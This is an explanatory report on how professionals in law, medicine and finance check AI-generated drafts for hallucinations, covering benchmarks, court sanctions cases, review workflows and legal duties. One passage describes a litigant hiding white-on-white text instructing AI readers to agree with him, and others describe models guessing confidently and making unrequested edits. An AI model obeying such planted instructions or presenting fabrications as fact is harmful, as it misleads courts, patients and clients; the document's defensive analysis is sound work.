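# Human review of AI-generated text for hallucinations in law, medicine and finance

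## What hallucinations are and how checking for them became routine work

In human review of AI-generated text, a person checks what a language model has written before others rely on it, or soon afterwards. Lawyers now use language models to draft briefs, clinicians to draft notes of consultations, and accountants and analysts to draft reports and summaries of company filings. Some of what the models write is false, and the false parts read just like the true ones. A hallucination is content that a language model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Courts, hospitals and firms expect the professional whose name goes on the document to find any hallucinations in it.

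### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word), picks one, adds it and starts again. Developers shape these probabilities by training the model on an enormous body of writing, then training it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic tests score well. The program does not look up facts at any point in this loop. Because its training text included many thousands of legal citations, it can produce the names of two parties, a volume number, a page, a court and a year in the right order, and it does so by the same steps whether or not any court decided the case. The probable words usually match the true ones for a famous case, but often do not for an obscure one.

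The way developers test models makes this worse. Better Than Good's *Why AI models hallucinate* explains that most prominent benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so admitting ignorance scores no better than a mistake. A model that always guesses will sometimes be right, and so it rises in the rankings. One model in the blog's example had an error rate of 75% and declined to answer only 1% of the questions. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* observes that invented legal authorities also often favour the user who asked for them, which gives that user less reason to doubt them.

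### Fabrication, misrepresentation and omission

Hallucinations include fabrications, which cite or describe something that does not exist, and misrepresentations, which attribute to a real source something it does not say. Omissions, where the text leaves out something it should contain, are not hallucinations. Studies should count them separately, but the same reviewer has to catch them. The reviewer checks the text against a source record, meaning the reported case, the recording of the consultation, the ledger or the filing.

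| | Law | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A brief cites a judgment that no court gave | A note records an abdominal examination that the doctor never did | A report quotes a regulatory filing that the company never made |
| Misrepresentation | A brief cites a real judgment for a rule that the judges rejected | The patient said she had stopped her tablets; the note has her taking them daily | A summary turns the quarterly loss in the accounts into a profit |
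| Omission | A research memo leaves out the binding decision against the client | The note leaves out the penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned | A loan summary leaves out the clause that lets the lender demand early repayment |

These errors take different amounts of work to find. A search for an invented case returns no results, but a real case that does not support the point will turn up, so a reviewer has to read it. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that such a case may also survive a quick skim, because it often comes from a related area of law. An omission gives the reviewer nothing to look up, so they have to start from the source record and check what the draft leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) therefore proposes pointing out omissions as well as unsupported claims to the people who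 check deposition summaries.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors from court cases. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescribed cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Misdescribed cases and false quotations from real opinions are both misrepresentations in the sense used here, and together they made up about 46%. The true share of misrepresentations may well be higher, because the analysis covers only errors that somebody noticed, and invented cases are the easiest to notice.

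### Retrieval and its limits

The main technical remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, then gives the model those passages with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model can then copy a case name from a page instead of composing one, and the reader can open the source.

In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked general chatbots about federal court cases and found hallucination rates between 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) recounts. Varun Magesh and colleagues then tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that use retrieval. Their 2025 article, *Hallucination Free?*, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), reported rates of 17% to 33%. The two studies asked different questions, so the gap between their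 results does not measure the effect of retrieval alone, and both tested products of an earlier generation. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) relays a review of legal tech vendors' advertising by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, who concluded that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

Errors survive retrieval for several reasons, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems. The search may return passages on the topic that do not contain the answer. Two documents may conflict. A model may make poor use of material in the middle of a long input. In systems that search and write in several rounds, a false statement from one round can become the starting point of the next.

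Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) give the most detailed recent measurement in law in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* They combined two search methods with four language models and tested each of the eight resulting systems on 317 expert-validated questions, 149 on the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and 168 on a civil code in French. They split every answer into single claims and checked each claim against the evidence. The best system paired GPT-5 with BM25, a search method that matches keywords. On the GDPR questions, 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but an average answer made about 18 claims, so 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. (If errors were independent, the expected share would be 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%.) On the civil code questions, 8.3% of its answers contained one. The worst systems, which used the small model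 Llama-3.1-8B, made unsupported claims in nearly half of their answers.

The answer-level figure matters more to a reviewer because one unsupported claim is enough to spoil a filing, and half of the best system's 30 faulty GDPR answers had exactly one. The search method mattered as much as the model that wrote the answers. When Das and colleagues kept GPT-5 but replaced keyword matching with E5, which compares meanings, the share of faulty GDPR answers rose from 20.1% to 36.2%. With GPT-4, the same change lowered the share from 30.9% to 20.1%. A firm therefore cannot infer a product's reliability from the name of its model. Questions that rested on a false assumption were especially likely to lead to hallucinations, although the set contained only 13 such questions.

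Retrieval works much better against fabrication than against misrepresentation. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations on legal cases, medical guidelines, research questions and coding, separately scores whether a reference is correct and whether the source supports the content. The Decoder reports that, on the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search had 6.4% reference errors and 51.6% content errors. Error rates also rose as conversations went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn came back later. The questions are hard by design, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday work. The gap between the two kinds of error is more useful, because it means a reviewer who only confirms that each source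 exists will miss most of the errors that a model with web search still makes.

### What the models of late 2026 score

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, covered by *Nature*, that tested 50 known quirks of language models by repeating the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The new models almost never cited academic sources that do not exist. The analysis was a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, cautioned that fabricated references in published papers have nonetheless increased since 2023, probably in part because people still use older models.

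Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the best model in autumn 2026 on AA-Omniscience v1.1, a test of factual recall by the company Artificial Analysis. It scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), a short item on a minor news site, reports that rate for the same test. In June 2026, the test's hallucination rate measured how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance, counting only questions it could not answer, as the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains. Rates then ran from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If version 1.1 counts in the same way, 4.2% is how often Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one, not the share of false sentences in a document.

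It also isn't the error rate a reviewer needs, which is the share of outputs that contain at least one error before review. That share depends on the model, the task, the documents and the length of the text. Das and colleagues' answer-level figures come closest to it for legal questions, but the newest model they tested was GPT-5, which has since had successors. Ambient scribes, which are programs that draft a clinical note from the audio of a consultation, have their own error rates.

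### Old checks, new drafts

Professionals checked documents long before AI-generated text. In a cite-check, a lawyer or an assistant confirms that each cited authority exists, is quoted correctly and supports the point. Doctors read and signed notes that typists or trainees had prepared. Finance departments required a second person to approve a payment or a ledger entry. Each routine ended in a sign-off, in which a named professional takes responsibility for the text. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* argues that lawyers' existing duties cover AI for the same reason they cover a typist or a junior associate, and that lawyers probably need no new rule.

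But these checks developed in response to human mistakes, such as a wrong page number, a misheard dose or swapped digits. Lawyers have always stretched the meaning of cases, as NYSBA notes, but invented citations are more typical of generative AI than of people. A complete citation used to be fair evidence that someone had looked at the case, so a busy checker could assume the case existed. Checkers can't safely make that assumption about a draft written by a model.

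The volume of AI-assisted writing also grew. In a Law360 Pulse survey cited in Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt cases, filed in two California counties this year. These signs do not prove that AI was used, as Stanford HAI acknowledges in the headline *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses but Proving It Is Another Matter*. More drafts mean more checking, and Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that checking can use up the hours the tool saved. Polished prose also invites automation bias, the tendency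 to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### Mata v. Avianca and the count of court decisions

The problem became famous through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in federal court in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers had only a limited research subscription and used ChatGPT to find precedents. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with quotations and internal citations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found bad faith and imposed a penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

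Courts had issued such decisions before *Mata*. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database he began in April 2025, lists a ruling by Brazil's electoral court from 14 April 2023 and an Australian one from May 2023. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained an allegation. The database held 87 cases on 18 May 2025, when The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025) covered it. It held 912 in a version whose newest decision dates from 23 January 2026, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 from the database's page for 10 October 2026. The latest published count is 2,334, from Robert's *ABA Journal* profile of 23 November, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

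Most of these filings came from people who represented themselves. Vaquill attributed 885 of the 1,492 American entries as of October to them and 587 to lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Sullivan & Cromwell, a large firm, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with invented citations, according to AEI. Courts seldom establish which tool a lawyer used, but where they did, Vaquill found both ChatGPT and products made for lawyers.

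The number of new cases has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Part of the decline may disappear as he finds and adds older decisions.

None of these counts yields an error rate. An entry exists only if a false statement got past whoever prepared the filing, an opponent or a judge noticed it, the judge wrote about it, and Charlotin or a correspondent could find the decision. Many decisions of American state trial courts never enter a searchable database, as The Volokh Conspiracy noted. Clio divides about 955 American cases by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed in the country since January 2023 and gets one in 41,000. That figure is too low because the numerator leaves out errors that nobody caught, as Clio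 acknowledges, and the denominator includes lawsuits in which nobody used AI.

Medicine and finance have even less of a public record, because consultation notes are confidential and most ledgers stay inside the firm. Errors there come to light when a document is public, as with a KPMG report on AI that was full of hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026). An audit that starts from the documents doesn't depend on complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes such an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Its conservative estimate is 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone, of which preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction.

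## Choosing which outputs to review, and at what point

An organisation that wants to find errors before a court or the press does must decide where in its workflow to put a review stage, a fixed point at which a person checks model output. It has four options: test the tool before anyone uses it, have a person approve each draft before release, send reviewers only the drafts that look suspect, or check a sample of the texts after release.

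### Testing before deployment

Before launch, testers run the tool on material whose correct answers they already know and count the errors. This can screen out a tool that is generally unreliable. Testing delays the launch but does not slow the production of later texts. It cannot prevent errors in those texts, and the results apply only to the version tested, so testers have to repeat the process when the vendor changes the model.

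During procurement, Ontario tested ambient AI scribes from 20 vendors on two simulated consultations. Nine invented patient information, 12 recorded information wrongly and 17 missed key details, according to the news story *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Every product made errors, yet the province approved all 20, and doctors received the list in 2024, as Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports. The accuracy of the notes made up only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario could earn up to 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. The province's auditor general recommended minimum passing thresholds for future purchases, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

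Two consultations are also too few. A tool that makes an error in 5% of its notes will produce two error-free notes about 90% of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90). Testers need about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error from a tool that errs in 1% of its notes, assuming errors are independent and the testers notice every one.

### Approval of each draft

One option is for a reviewer to check the whole draft against the source record before it goes out. Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, calls this the only control that addresses a claim's accuracy before the claim does damage, but also the most expensive, slowest and least scalable. The reviewer can catch fabrications, misrepresentations and omissions before anyone relies on the text. This delays the draft by the reading time plus the wait for a reviewer.

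Approval cannot stop errors that the reviewer overlooks. Marks & Clerk considers confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what one expected to find, a serious weakness of human review. Approval also cannot stop errors that the document itself gives no sign of. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. Reading the false transcripts more carefully would have achieved little. Opposing counsel exposed them by obtaining an independent transcript, finding 39 discrepancies and contacting the transcriber.

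A model's output needs checking even when its inputs have been checked. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a lawyer declared that he had given an AI program published cases he had researched himself and expected it to write the brief. The resulting brief cited cases that do not exist, which no one discovered until the court looked up the citations.

### Review of flagged outputs only

A rule, a complaint or automated screening flags suspect drafts for people to read, and the rest go out without delay. The process cannot catch a larger share of the bad drafts than it flags. If it flags 80% of them and reviewers correct 90% of those, it catches 72%, and reviewers never see the 20% that were not flagged. Flags work well for errors that a program can look up, such as a citation that matches no reported case, but poorly for omissions.

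People also tend to fix only the flagged passage. Ehrlich (2025) recounts the *Lacey* case, in which a lawyer sent an AI-generated outline to co-counsel at another firm, who worked it into a brief that nobody cite-checked. The special master, a person appointed by the court to handle part of a case, could not find two of the cited decisions and emailed the lawyers. They refiled the brief the same day, removing those two citations but leaving the other false ones. When a passage is flagged, the reviewer should therefore check the entire document.

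For court filings, automated flags can supplement human approval but not replace it. In *Rodriguez v. Rodriguez* (2026), a Florida appeals court quoted an earlier ruling that filers cannot meet their duty by having AI check their citations. The court ordered the person who filed the petition to supply a copy of every cited case that exists, with the supporting language highlighted.

### Sampling after release

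Reviewers can also check a random sample of the texts already in use, reading each in full. This measures the error rate without adding delay, but it doesn't stop errors before use. Suppose a department releases 4,000 texts a month and 5% contain an error. A random sample of 400 should include about 20 of the 200 texts with errors, leaving the other 180 in circulation. If the checkers miss nothing, the sample also estimates the error rate to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough to show that a tool has become much worse since an update. Marks & Clerk similarly says that an audit after the fact can find systemic problems but may not undo a specific harm.

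The sample has to be random, because complaints lead only to errors that somebody noticed.

### Assigning an output to a check

According to Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), the State Bar of California wants people to check all AI-generated content against primary materials and review it independently. That is manageable when there is little to read. Marks & Clerk instead advises firms to identify the highest-risk output and concentrate their people on it. Firms can do most of this sorting by asking five questions.

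1. How bad would an error be? Consider the worst plausible error, since the average one is usually harmless. If a single error could injure someone, cost a client a legal right or misstate money that others rely on, start from approval of each draft. If the worst outcome is annoyance, start from sampling.
2. Can anyone undo it? A correction helps only if it arrives before people act on the text. Where it can't, choose approval even for moderate harm.
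3. Would anyone notice later? A recipient with the knowledge and a reason to check gives the organisation a second chance. If nobody would notice, move the check to before release.
4. How many outputs are there? Multiply the number by the minutes each one needs and compare the result with the hours reviewers have. If the work does not fit, produce fewer drafts, add reviewers, or separate out the milder kinds and review only the flagged ones, with a random sample of the rest. Shortening the reading is not an option, because it turns the check into a formality.
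5. Does a source record exist? Without one, a reviewer can judge only whether the text sounds right. Either create the record first, for example by keeping the audio, or write the text without the model.

Whichever of these assignments is used, the system should be tested before deployment. A sample of the texts that reviewers approve should also be rechecked occasionally to show how many errors the reviewers miss.

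The table applies the questions to three documents. The volumes are examples.

| | Court brief | Reply to a patient | Internal market summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible error | An invented authority; the client loses and the lawyer faces sanctions | A wrong dose, or reassurance about a dangerous symptom | A wrong figure in the morning briefing |
| Can anyone undo it? | In part, but the filing is on the record | Not once the patient has acted | Usually, with a correction the same day |
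| Would anyone notice? | Perhaps the opponent or the judge | The patient probably would not | Colleagues who follow the company often would |
| Number | A few a week | 60 a day | 200 a day |
| Source record | Reported cases and the case file | The patient's chart | Company filings and price data |
| Assignment | Approval of each draft | Approval of each draft | Sampling, with flags for figures |

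The brief is the easy one. The harm is serious, the number is small and the cases are there to read.

The fourth question is the difficult one for the patient replies. Reviewing sixty replies a day at three minutes each takes three hours. If clinicians can spare only two, the clinic has to take some messages out of the queue, and the safest to remove are those with no clinical content. For example, it can answer questions about opening hours with fixed text that no model writes. If the queue is still too long, the remaining replies have to wait, and the clinic needs another route, such as the telephone, for anything urgent.

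Reading all 200 of a bank's daily market summaries, at five minutes each, would take almost 17 hours a day and prevent only errors that a short correction can fix. Instead, a program can compare each share price in the text with the price data and flag mismatches, while somebody reads a random sample to check the prose. The right level of review depends on how the text is used, so this arrangement is suitable only while the summaries stay internal. If an analyst wants to paste a paragraph into a report for clients, or a trader is about to act on it, the answers to the first two questions change and somebody has to approve the passage first.

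### JMOR Properties and the wrong draft

Reviewing and approving a draft does not help if a different draft is sent out. A lawyer said this had happened to him in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a case in Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal. He had petitioned the court to review a trial judge's order before the case was over. The petition cited a nonexistent decision, supposedly from the same court, and real decisions that did not support his point. Nobody appeared for the other side to object. The judges dismissed the petition on 30 June, listed many of the false citations and asked the lawyer why they should not sanction him.

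He said that he normally has AI software do the research and write the first draft, then verifies every citation and revises. He said he had done so here and had removed all the false authorities, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's initial draft. He promised to check in future that he was submitting the correct version. The judges did not decide whether this account was true. They held that a mix-up of drafts does not excuse failing to verify the citations in the document filed, and on 12 August they referred him to the Florida Bar.

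He also gave the court the version he said he had meant to file. It left out the controlling law against him, settled since at least 1979, under which the court had no jurisdiction. So even by his own account, his check had removed the fabrications without catching that omission.

A check applies only to the version of the text that the reviewer read. If a lawyer verifies every citation in a revised petition, that does not establish that the citations in the initial draft are accurate, even if the two share a title and most of their words. The check also doesn't cover edits made afterward, so the released text should be exactly the one the reviewer checked.

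Hopkins draws the same lesson from the case and wants approval tied to a specific version, so that any later change is visible. In practice, the author finishes all edits and converts the draft to the format in which it will go out. The reviewer checks that file and records its hash, a short string that a program computes from the file's contents and that changes if any character changes. The person who files or sends the document computes the hash again and stops if the two hashes differ. If someone has to make a late change, they run a comparison of the two versions, and the reviewer checks each changed passage and whatever depends on it. The comparison has to cover the whole document, especially when a language model made the change, because a model asked to fix one paragraph may return the whole document with small changes elsewhere.

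A file may also contain text that isn't visible on the page. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, which Hopkins also describes, a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in his filings, most of it instructions for any AI system reading them to agree with him. The attempt failed because the Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the matter. But if a model summarises such a document, a reviewer who checks the summary against the printed page won't see everything the model read. Extracting the file's plain text exposes the hidden lines.

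Ontario's auditor general wants clinicians to confirm that they have reviewed an AI-generated note before it becomes final, according to a summary by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). Like the Florida lawyer's assurance, this confirmation records only a claim that someone read the text. It is more useful if the software ties it to one version of the note and clears it when the note changes.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

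Many people doubt that item-by-item review can keep up with the volume of text that models produce. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states the argument mathematically. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. Proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers skip some outputs or read all of them less carefully. If p is the probability that an output contains an error and d is the probability that a reviewer detects it, the expected number of missed errors is V × p × (1 − d). This number rises both because V has grown and because d has fallen.

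Suppose two reviewers together have 50 hours a week, just enough to spend 15 minutes on each of 200 drafts. If 10% of the drafts contain an error and the reviewers detect 80% of those, they miss four a week. If the volume then doubles, they spend half as long on each draft, and detection falls to 50%, they miss 20 a week. From outside, the process looks twice as productive. Naito describes the result as formal approval, in which the institution keeps approving drafts and reporting throughput while examining little.

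Hiring does not solve this if the load compounds. If the load grows at a yearly rate g, and capacity starts at s times the load and grows each year by a fixed fraction a of its original size, capacity runs out after t years, where (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at). An office that starts with twice the capacity it needs and faces a load growing 30% a year runs out after 2.6 years if it hires nobody, and after about 3.9 years if it adds a tenth of its original staff every year. Better models may not help either. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

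Some evidence supports this worry. Naito cites research finding that when promotions cut the hours American patent examiners get per application, the examiners search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. In *Gouldy v. Chiasson*, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Considering Whether Litigant Should Be Barred from Further Self-Represented Filings* (2026), Florida appeal judges complained that digging into AI-generated filings takes time from other cases. The litigant's overlong brief raised fifteen issues and cited a case that does not exist. Marks & Clerk argues that a legal AI tool may process thousands of pages while a lawyer reads one, so a firm that buys the tool for speed may be giving up the review that would make it safe.

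Naito's remedy is to limit what reaches the reviewers without judging its content. An institution would cap review time (at 100 hours a week, for instance), carry unfinished work over to the next week, and limit how many submissions each verified person may make. It would also score each submission on features that anyone can count, which for a court filing might be its length, the number of exhibits and the number of legal provisions it invokes. To calculate the score, the institution would divide each count by the median for past filings, raise any result below 1 to 1, and multiply the results together, weighting each feature if the data support it. Without weights, a filing at twice the median on all three features would score 8. Submitters would have to spend extra time of their own on any submission that scored above a threshold. The institution would also run audits, planting known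 errors in the queue to check whether the reading was getting worse.

In Naito's simulations, the full package postpones overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. This advantage disappears in most runs if submitters learn to get around the score within about six years. Naito says that his contribution is theoretical and that he assumed the parameter ranges. The inequality is hard to dispute, since nobody can spend more hours than they have, but it is unknown how soon a given institution will reach the limit.

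Marks & Clerk lists more modest alternatives, including using a different AI to check the output, comparing drafts with an authoritative database, and giving the riskiest content more human attention. Naito objects that somebody must then verify the AI checker, at least where a person remains accountable for the result.

But only a check of the output itself can stop a particular error, such as a misstated case in a brief, before the output is used. Limits and caps reduce reviewers' workload, sampling finds errors only afterwards, and policies don't examine individual outputs. Marks & Clerk concedes that individual checks are needed to stop such errors but doubts that firms can afford them. Naito's design keeps these checks and aims to give reviewers enough time to do them properly.

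The objection also applies less widely than it seems to. Naito applies it where anyone may submit, as in courts, patent offices and peer review. He excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the caseload and its reviewers may keep pace. A law firm or a bank controls V too, since it decides how many drafts its own people generate. Competition makes restraint harder, and Marks & Clerk expects cheaper AI-assisted work to raise the number of matters per lawyer. But a firm that counts the hours its people spend checking can set its own cap. When the reviewers' hours run out, the remaining drafts wait, and the firm generates fewer the following week.

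## Who reviews, and who answers for a missed error

A cap on drafts protects reviewers' time, but an organisation still has to decide who reviews. Several people may read a text before it goes out, and usually one of them signs it. When an error gets through, courts and regulators tend to look first at the signer, even if someone else was supposed to catch it.

### Reviewers in law, medicine and finance

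In a law firm, an associate (an employed lawyer who is not a partner) often writes the brief, a paralegal (a trained assistant who is not a lawyer) or another associate checks the citations, and a partner reads and signs the brief. A paralegal can confirm that a case exists and that a quotation matches the judgment, but deciding whether the case supports the point takes legal training. In American courts, a lawyer from another state usually needs local counsel, a lawyer admitted to that court who sponsors the visitor and often signs the filings too.

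Doctors and nurses generally review and sign the notes of their own consultations. Some hospitals also employ scribes, who write the note during the visit, and documentation specialists, who check that records are complete and support the billing codes. These staff can compare a draft with the recording, but only the doctor can confirm findings she didn't say aloud, such as what she felt when she pressed on the patient's abdomen.

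In a finance department, the preparer's manager checks a reconciliation or a report before passing it on. In an audit, the engagement partner answers for the whole team's work. If the client is listed in the United States, a reviewer from outside the team must also examine the main judgments before the firm issues its report. At a brokerage, compliance staff read messages to customers. They work under a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam.

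### The author, a colleague or a dedicated reviewer

An organisation can ask the author, a colleague, or a dedicated reviewer (on staff or at an outside company) to check the draft. The table compares these options on general grounds, not on measured catch rates.

| | The author | A colleague | A dedicated or outsourced reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the facts, and may have been in the room | Knows the field but has to learn the facts | Knows the checking routine, but may not notice that an important point is missing |
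| Independence | Low; tends to see what they meant to write | Higher, unless they assume the author has already checked | High, though an outside company wants to keep the contract |
| Time | Can start at once, often just before a deadline | Needs background reading and has other work | Has hours set aside, but drafts may queue |
| Cost | No extra staff, but expensive hours | Two professionals' hours on one text | Often a lower hourly rate, plus training, management and safeguards for confidential material |

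Authors know the most about a text but are the least likely to doubt it. Mondaq's *More Than A Fine* (2026) describes a government lawyer in North Carolina who accidentally saved another file over his brief, panicked and used AI to redraft it. He believed he had edited the new version adequately, but it misquoted one appeal court decision and attributed false quotations to other cases.

A colleague has more distance from the text but may not know what needs checking. Goodman, writing in the Law Gazette in 2026, recounts *Cork v Smith*, in which an English judge queried a citation from a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons. The associate replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The lawyers in charge of the case had not known that the associate was using AI. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, has a policy that would address this by requiring anyone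 who hands over AI-assisted work to say that they used AI, confirm that they checked the output and be able to supply the sources.

Dedicated checkers work best on questions that don't require knowledge of the case or patient. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case described in Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the partner who signed a faulty brief attributed the missed errors to an oversight in a paralegal's cite-check. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the wrong descriptions of the cited cases. A paralegal can sensibly confirm that each authority exists and each quotation matches, while a lawyer who knows the case reads each authority to check that it supports the point it is cited for. A clinic can divide the work similarly, with documentation staff comparing the draft with the audio and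 the clinician confirming the examination, diagnosis and plan.

### Is this a new occupation?

One Giant Leap's *How the verification economy is driving new AI careers*, a newsletter from an events business, claims that checking AI output is becoming a career of its own. It lists titles such as AI auditor, model validator and human-in-the-loop operator. But it gives no figures for vacancies or hires, and it concedes that many of these roles are informal or part of existing jobs.

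Employers' statements suggest that firms have mostly added reviewing AI output to existing jobs. Karen Jacks, chief technology officer at the law firm Bird & Bird, told Goodman that supervision is part of the business of law with or without AI. Alex Smith of iManage, which sells document software to law firms, said that the lawyer handling a case is responsible for the output, whoever or whatever produced it. Bird & Bird and Addleshaw Goddard both have senior legal technology staff, but Goodman quotes them on tools, policies and training, not on reading other people's drafts. In the decisions below, courts also fault partners, associates and local counsel for failing to check, and none of the decisions mentions a specialist in verifying AI output.

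This evidence is thin because it comes from a few large law firms and from cases that went wrong, and it has little bearing on hospitals or banks. Staffing data would settle the matter better, especially a comparison of the number of vacancies mainly for checking AI output before use with the hours existing staff spend on the same task.

A count of vacancies for reviewers should exclude jobs grading or training models for AI developers, though advertisements may also call this work AI review. Developers pay lawyers, doctors and accountants to write test questions and score the answers, and use the scores to measure or improve a model. Nobody files the graded answers in court or puts them in a patient's chart, and the graders don't sign off on anything a client relies on. A former grader may still bring useful experience of how models fail to a job reviewing such work.

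### Duties in law

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs civil filings in American federal trial courts. Every filing must be signed by at least one lawyer, or by the party if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule does not mention AI, but judges have applied it to AI-generated text anyway.

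In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied the rule in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case (National Law Review, *From Hallucination to Sanctions*, 2026). A lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. The judge held that submitting cases without reading them would break Rule 11 even if she believed his whole account. Guidelines from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma likewise say that a reasonable inquiry includes human verification and that automated output alone is not enough.

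The American Bar Association's ethics committee also addressed managers' duties in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Managing lawyers should set clear policies on AI, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow their professional duties. The opinion is advice on the association's model rules, and lawyers also have to check the binding rules set by each state.

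The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026) changed rule 2.515 so that, from 15 June, everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The change replaced differing local orders, and Florida's lower courts may no longer require filers to disclose AI use or make separate certifications about it.

In Florida, signers vouch for a document's good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification. On a plain reading, a lawyer who cites an invented case has made a false representation even if they honestly believed the case was real. A judge can then choose to impose sanctions, after notice and a hearing.

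### Duties in medicine and finance

California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, covers messages about clinical information that health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices generate with AI and send to patients. It does not cover administrative messages, such as appointment reminders and bills. Each covered message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human provider, unless a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. The law therefore lets a clinic choose between review and disclosure, and it does not specify how thorough the review must be.

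The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, places more of the duty on the firm. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have written procedures and a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep its people within the law. A principal may delegate the review of correspondence but remains responsible for it. Under Rule 2210, a principal must approve most advertisements and other material for the retail public before use, while firms can review ordinary correspondence according to risk. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, published in June 2024, FINRA reminded firms that these rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology.

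In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

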